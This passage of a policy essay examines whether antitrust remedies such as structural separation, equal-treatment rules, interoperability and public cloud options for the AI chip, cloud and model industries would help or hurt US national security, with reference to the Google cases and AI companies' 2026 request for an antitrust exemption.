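He describes how this has harmed the military. Critics accuse TransDigm, a parts supplier, of buying up makers of rare aircraft components and then raising prices. L3, another contractor, kept winning work after admitting in 2015 that it had knowingly supplied defective weapon sights. The Pentagon also has fewer alternative suppliers in a crisis, because few companies still know how to make certain parts. A 2018 Pentagon report found that China was the sole supplier of several specialty chemicals used in munitions and missiles.

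The 67% figure probably overstates the effect of mergers. Once the Pentagon has chosen a fighter jet, the company that designed it is usually the only one that can build the next batch, however many companies competed at the start. But the same thing can happen in cloud computing, where a military agency that has built its software around one company's cloud will find it expensive to leave, even if several companies bid for the original contract.

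Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, gave a similar warning when he defended the government's antitrust case against Qualcomm, which makes the chips that connect phones to mobile networks. He wrote that relying on one national champion meant "artificially concentrating vulnerability in a single point". The Justice Department disagreed and, with support from Pentagon officials, told an appeals court in 2019 that weakening Qualcomm could make the United States lose its lead in 5G. The court ruled for Qualcomm the following year.

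The comparison with weapons makers has limits. A company that builds missiles has one main customer, and it may close a factory when that customer stops buying. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to businesses worldwide, so they would stay in the market without the Pentagon's business, and officials can check their prices against commercial ones.

The Pentagon also has less leverage over such companies. In 2018 Google refused to continue working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and declined to bid for military cloud contracts. It has since relaxed its policy on military work. Ellis and Frederick treat the refusals as proof that Google is not a national champion. The refusals also support Sitaraman's argument for more suppliers, because a refusal by one company matters more when there are only two or three others.

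The Pentagon has since found more suppliers without a breakup. In 2021 it canceled JEDI, the cloud contract that was Bateman's main example, and in 2022 it split the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In July 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All but Google were founded in 2015 or later. Sitaraman had feared that the Pentagon would have no competitive alternatives to the giants, but so far this has not happened in AI models. The Pentagon may still depend on the giants indirectly, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from them.

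### The four layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is the supply chain behind AI products. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, a question typed into ChatGPT, an application, went to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

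Chips are the most concentrated layer. Making the smallest ones requires machines that cost up to $200 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Narechania and Sitaraman counted two companies able to make the most advanced chips, TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. In 2022 TSMC had 58.5% of the business of making chips for other companies, and Samsung had 15.8%.

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors used in AI ranged from 80 to 95%. The company has grown much larger since then, and its data center revenue rose 110% in the past year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips to rely less on Nvidia. Some of the dominant company's strongest challengers in chip design are therefore giants that Neo-Brandeisians want to break up.

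Three companies dominate cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman, using figures from around 2021, put Amazon's market share at 30 to 40% and Microsoft's at about 20%, with Google further behind. More recent figures in Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, from early 2026, are 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. Amazon's share may have fallen a little, although analysts measure the market in different ways.

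Few companies can afford to build data centers on this scale, and customers find it hard to leave their provider. They may have to rewrite software and retrain staff, and some providers charge "egress fees" to customers who move their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch.

Narechania and Sitaraman expected high training costs to leave only one or a few models for each type of task. The model layer has been more open than they expected, with several American developers competing against each other and against DeepSeek. The large technology companies still have a stake in the newer developers they funded, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

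Applications are the least concentrated layer, since a small team can build one on top of someone else's model. But if many applications run on the same model or in the same cloud, a failure there can take them all down.

### How one failure spreads

An outage in Amazon's cloud in October 2025 demonstrated this dependence. Amazon traced it to a fault in the software that manages internet addresses at its data centers in Northern Virginia. The software left a database service's address blank, so other programs could not find the database. Several of Amazon's own cloud services depended on it and began to fail, and then so did the customers' systems that relied on those services.

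WhatsApp, Signal, Reddit and Snapchat went down, and some people could not access their bank accounts. Later that month Microsoft's cloud also failed, taking down the websites of Capital One, Alaska Airlines, Kroger and Costco. The failure also disrupted some of the pages where Microsoft reports outages.

More cloud companies would not necessarily mean less downtime. Suppose ten equal providers each fail for one day a year, on different days. The average customer loses one day of service, the same as with a single provider that fails for one day a year. But when the single provider fails, every customer loses service at once, and an enemy has to disable only one target to cause this. For national security, the risk of everyone losing service at once matters more than average downtime. Large providers might also fail less often than small ones, because they can spend more on security and backup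 systems.

The October outages were short and mostly inconvenienced consumers and businesses. They show how a failure spreads, but not that an attacker could cause one at will or keep it going. Also, not every breakup would help. If Amazon had to sell its cloud business, the same software would still run the same data centers in Virginia under a new owner. Customers would be safer only if they could spread their work across several clouds, or if the cloud business were smaller.

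### Bottlenecks outside American law

ASML and TSMC would be harder to replace than any cloud company, but US antitrust law gives courts no practical way to break up ASML, which is Dutch, or to create a second TSMC. The danger with TSMC also comes mostly from its location. China claims Taiwan, and a blockade or invasion could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips.

Breaking up Nvidia would leave several chip designers dependent on the same Taiwanese factories. The giants' own AI chips also come largely from TSMC. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that this layer needs something other than antitrust and support government investment in American chipmaking.

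Concentration among American buyers can still make a shortage worse. Apple reportedly reserved all of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips in 2020. During the shortage that followed, TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of those for networking equipment and PCs. A startup or a small defense contractor would have struggled to get a place in the queue.

The same bottlenecks give the United States power over China. Washington and its allies can keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China largely because only one company, in an allied country, makes them. If ten companies made such machines, Beijing could probably find one willing to sell. New suppliers would therefore make the United States safer only if they were in America or in countries that enforce the same export controls.

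## Proposed remedies for AI and their own security risks

US antitrust law can reach the American cloud companies and model developers, but not the Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chip factories. In October 2023, Narechania and Sitaraman circulated proposals for every layer of the AI stack, and the Yale Law & Policy Review published the final version in 2024. Most of them adapt old rules for railroads, telephone companies and other utilities.

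### Why they prefer rules to lawsuits

Narechania and Sitaraman favor ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a legislature or agency sets for a whole sector in advance. They expect lawsuits to fail.

Suppose a cloud company rents computing power to AI developers and also sells its own model. The computing power for a given job costs the company $60 to supply, and it charges outside developers $100. Every developer, including the company's own model team, spends another $20 on other things. An outside developer must therefore charge at least $120 to break even, while the cloud company can charge $110 for the same job and still make $30.

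Lawyers call this a price squeeze, and an outside developer that sued over it would probably lose. In a 2009 case about AT&T's internet lines, the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals has no duty to set prices that let them compete. The developer could not claim predatory pricing, because the price of 110 is above the 80 it costs the company to provide its model. Even if the price were below cost, the developer would have to show that the company could later recoup its losses.

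Lawsuits also take years, and each addresses only one company's conduct. A developer may be afraid to sue the company whose computers it uses. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer an agency with technical staff, and want it to start soon because an industry gains the power to block regulation as it grows.

Early rules can also rest on bad forecasts. Narechania and Sitaraman, for example, expected less competition among models than there has been. They would probably answer that the chip and cloud layers have changed much less, which is a good reason to regulate those first.

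### Separating clouds from models

Structural separation bars a company from owning businesses at both of two specified layers. In 1906 Congress stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, because a railroad that owned a coal mine could overcharge rival mines. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it.

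In the example, the cloud company's model business would become independent and pay 100 for computing power, like its rivals. The outside developer could then compete. But no developer could sell for less than 120 without losing money, so customers who had been paying 110 would pay more unless computing power got cheaper. An independent cloud company could still overcharge everyone or favor some customers, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal-treatment rules and, in some cases, regulated prices.

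They would not yet separate chip makers from cloud providers because they consider it an open question how much cloud companies gain from designing their own chips. Sitaraman was less cautious in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper with former White House official Alex Pascal, which suggested that chip makers could also be separated from cloud providers.

The most detailed plan comes from Asad Ramzanali, who works at the Vanderbilt research group that Sitaraman directs. His *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) would separate the business of renting out hardware and the basic tools for building on it from the business of providing AI models, applications and finished software. The separated companies could not share staff or board members. The rules would not cover data centers that a company uses only for itself, as Meta does, so a company could comply by keeping its data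 centers for its own models and no longer renting out computing power. Google is unlikely to give up its cloud revenue, but if it did, customers would have one fewer cloud provider.

Bateman's objection about military cloud contracts is weak here because this kind of breakup would leave the cloud business intact. Ramzanali thinks Amazon's cloud might even be worth more on its own, partly because companies that compete with Amazon's other businesses would be more willing to use it.

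Separation would do more harm at the model layer. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, and can fund this work from its search profits. An independent model business would have to rent computing power and find investors. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with money from the tech giants, and a strict separation rule might forbid such investments too. The most serious security objection to separation is that the United States could lose some of the money and engineering behind its best models while Chinese companies remained integrated.

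### Equal treatment and hostile customers

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company keep both businesses but requires it to serve its rivals on equal terms, usually at published prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such rules at several layers of the AI industry. Chip designers and factories would have to treat customers equally while chips are scarce, and cloud companies would have to accept every customer. Companies that sell data or access to models could face the same duty.

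The cloud company in the example would now have to charge its own model team 100 as well, but that payment would stay within the company. The model team could keep selling at 110 and record a loss of 10, while the cloud business recorded a profit of 40, and the company would still make 30. A regulator would have to check that the price of the model covered the published price of computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that such rules may be "second-best" because they are harder to enforce than separation and customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

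Ramzanali would ban practices including egress fees, private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, special treatment for some customers when supply is short, and free cloud credits. The credits can tie a startup to one provider, but they also subsidize its early work, so this ban could hurt some of the newcomers it is supposed to help.

A duty to serve everyone might also help an adversary. A front company for the Chinese military could use an American data center to rent chips it could not legally buy. Ramzanali limits the duty to "lawful and reasonable use" and would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. He would also cap foreign adversaries' ownership of American cloud companies, for instance at 25%, but this would not restrict who rents from those companies. Protection against front companies therefore depends on the identity checks, which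 a determined intelligence service may be able to get around.

Such checks add costs that large companies can bear more easily than small companies can. They also require judgment. A hostile customer could put millions of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, so a developer needs some right to refuse service. The broader that right is, the more easily a dominant company can use security as a pretext for excluding a competitor.

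Equal treatment could cause trouble in a war, when the Pentagon would need priority. Ramzanali's plan allows for this by listing cloud computing as critical infrastructure in its own right, which he says would let the government use the Defense Production Act to reserve capacity for defense.

### Switching clouds and sharing data

Interoperability rules require a company's systems to work with those of other companies. Narechania and Sitaraman compare them to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change provider. They suggest common interfaces so that a developer could move from one cloud to another, or replace one company's model with another's, without rewriting its software.

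Suppose a second cloud company charges 85 for the computing power in the example, but moving there would cost the outside developer too much. If an interoperability rule made the move cheap, the developer's total cost would fall from 120 to 105, and it could undercut the first company's price of 110. The first company might also lower its prices to avoid losing customers.

The same rule would help in an outage. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that customers cannot easily restart their systems on another provider's cloud because the clouds are incompatible. Of their proposals, this one most directly addresses the single point of failure that the October 2025 outage exposed, without making any cloud company smaller.

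Ramzanali proposes having an agency decide which products must work together and requiring cloud companies to transfer customers' data for free. He acknowledges that a large transfer can take days and a full move can take months, so a customer would need a working copy elsewhere before an outage began.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, tried to apply some of these remedies to military purchasing. According to Ramzanali's summary, their Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2024 would have required the Pentagon to consider using several clouds "where feasible and advantageous". The requirement was mild, since an official could consider several clouds and still choose one. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

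Common standards carry their own security risk. If every cloud used the same interface, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit it on all of them. More engineers would also be looking for flaws, so it is hard to say whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

Making companies share data is riskier than letting customers move their own, because a customer who moves its data chooses where it goes. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train a model together through "federated learning", in which each company keeps its raw data and contributes only what the model learns from it. Every participant would still get the improved model, and so would a spy at any one of them. The Xerox order showed that foreign competitors can benefit when the government makes a leading company share its technology.

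### Public money and public computers

Narechania and Sitaraman support industrial policy for chips, meaning public investment in domestic production. Congress committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors in 2022. They warn that grants to dominant companies can entrench their dominance, and want officials to consider competition when awarding the money. The program aimed for at least two large manufacturing clusters but did not commit to having different companies run them.

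A remedy can improve security without increasing competition. If TSMC builds a factory in Arizona, a blockade of Taiwan does less damage, but TSMC is as dominant as before. For national security, moving production probably matters more than changing who owns it.

At the cloud layer, they propose a public option, a government service that runs alongside private ones. If a public cloud charged 70 in the example, the outside developer's cost would fall to 90, and the private company would have to lower its price or lose the customer. They also propose customer-owned cooperatives. Universities, nonprofits and the government could jointly own a cloud for research, and any surplus would go to them instead of to outside shareholders.

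Sitaraman and Pascal extend the public option to AI in a proposal they call "public AI". The government would own data centers and hire staff to train its own models, while regulating private AI companies much like utilities. They want officials to have an alternative when a supplier refuses to cooperate, and cite Elon Musk's decision to withhold Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack. They also argue that if a model proves extremely dangerous, government staff in a classified facility should be the first to encounter it.

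Existing programs are much smaller. A national research program that gives academics computing power relies partly on contributions from the dominant AI companies. The Department of Energy requested $455 million for its AI initiative, less than half a percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2025.

Sitaraman and Pascal answer concerns about cost by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed, the federal Covid vaccine program. These programs show that Washington can pay for urgent technology. But Warp Speed paid private companies to develop and make the vaccines, which is closer to the contracting that Sitaraman and Pascal want to reduce. A modest public cloud could still be useful for classified work and safety tests, even if it were too small to affect commercial prices.

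A public system would need chips too, so it would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC. It would also give more power to a government that, as Sitaraman and Pascal concede, has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. They ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight, but the same government would have to provide both.

### Who should assess the risks, and when

*AI Antitrust and National Security*, an Institute for Security and Technology research project on remedies for AI companies, argues that breakups, interoperability mandates and data-sharing requirements could all disrupt systems that matter to national security. The project would have courts consider security when choosing a remedy, but would not change the test for whether a company has broken the law. It does not propose exempting companies that matter to defense.

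Pearl (2026) wrote *National Security Cannot Be an Afterthought in Antitrust Enforcement* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Pearl argues that, before the government commits to enforcement, security experts should examine how remedies could affect America's technological position relative to China. Bateman asked for a similar assessment in 2019, but at a later stage, before a breakup.

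Once a court has found a violation, a security review can improve the court's order, for instance by keeping a military service running during a sale. But a review before the government commits to a case could prevent it from being brought, and the company would keep its monopoly without a court hearing the evidence against it. The government still needs to plan early, because prosecutors who have spent years demanding a breakup may be reluctant to change course.

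A second CSIS paper, *National Security and Competition Policy* (Surnow, 2026), recommends a two-test standard for judging the security implications of antitrust actions and whether those implications justify going beyond the consumer welfare standard. Neo-Brandeisians would then have to make their security case for each action, instead of using it as a reason to change the law in all cases.

Any such review needs to cover the risks of both the remedy and doing nothing. Chertoff and the Pentagon officials disagreed about this in the Qualcomm case. A review that covers only the damage a breakup might do will almost always favor the existing company.

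### What the judges ordered in the Google cases

The government sued Google over search in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Those competitors must meet data security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. The order shows that a court can require data sharing and still exclude hostile companies, although it depends on officials to identify them.

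The advertising case resembles the cloud example more closely. Google ran both an exchange where publishers sell advertising space and the software they use to sell it. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together. According to Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026), the Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both businesses.

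On September 2, 2026, Brinkema ordered Google to change how its digital ads system works but refused to break it up, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She considered a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Her order is meant to limit how much Google can favor itself over rival advertising companies, Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reported. Montoya thinks the two rulings together do very little to Google's monopolies.

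Brinkema chose the weaker kind of remedy by Narechania and Sitaraman's reasoning, because someone now has to monitor Google's behavior. Her order will test that view. The cases also support their complaint about delay, since the search case took almost five years to produce a remedy and the advertising case took more than three and a half. But Congress has been no faster. A House committee investigated the platforms in 2020, and the bipartisan bills that followed never became law.

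### The request to slow down together

In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Without an exemption, competitors that agree to delay new products risk a lawsuit for restraining trade. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to put an AI exemption into the annual defense bill.

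Days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of already having illegally agreed to slow down, at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), antimonopoly writers Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao agreed with the administration about the motive, calling the request a ruse, and proposed a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

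Some kinds of cooperation may not need an antitrust exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion. Agreeing on when to release the next model would slow development most, but it is harder to defend than sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw.

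The companies' request for permission to slow down is hard to reconcile with their argument that the United States cannot risk a breakup because China would catch up. They could answer that a short pause for safety would do less harm than a permanent loss of scale, but they would then be accepting that some things matter more than speed.

If AI development needs to slow down, the breakups and new entrants that Neo-Brandeisians favor would make it harder for companies to agree to do so, because four companies can agree more easily than forty. A law that set the same limits for every developer would remove the need for such an agreement. It would also fit Narechania and Sitaraman's preference for rules set in advance. But an American law would not bind developers in China, so its effect on security would depend partly on whether Beijing accepted similar limits.
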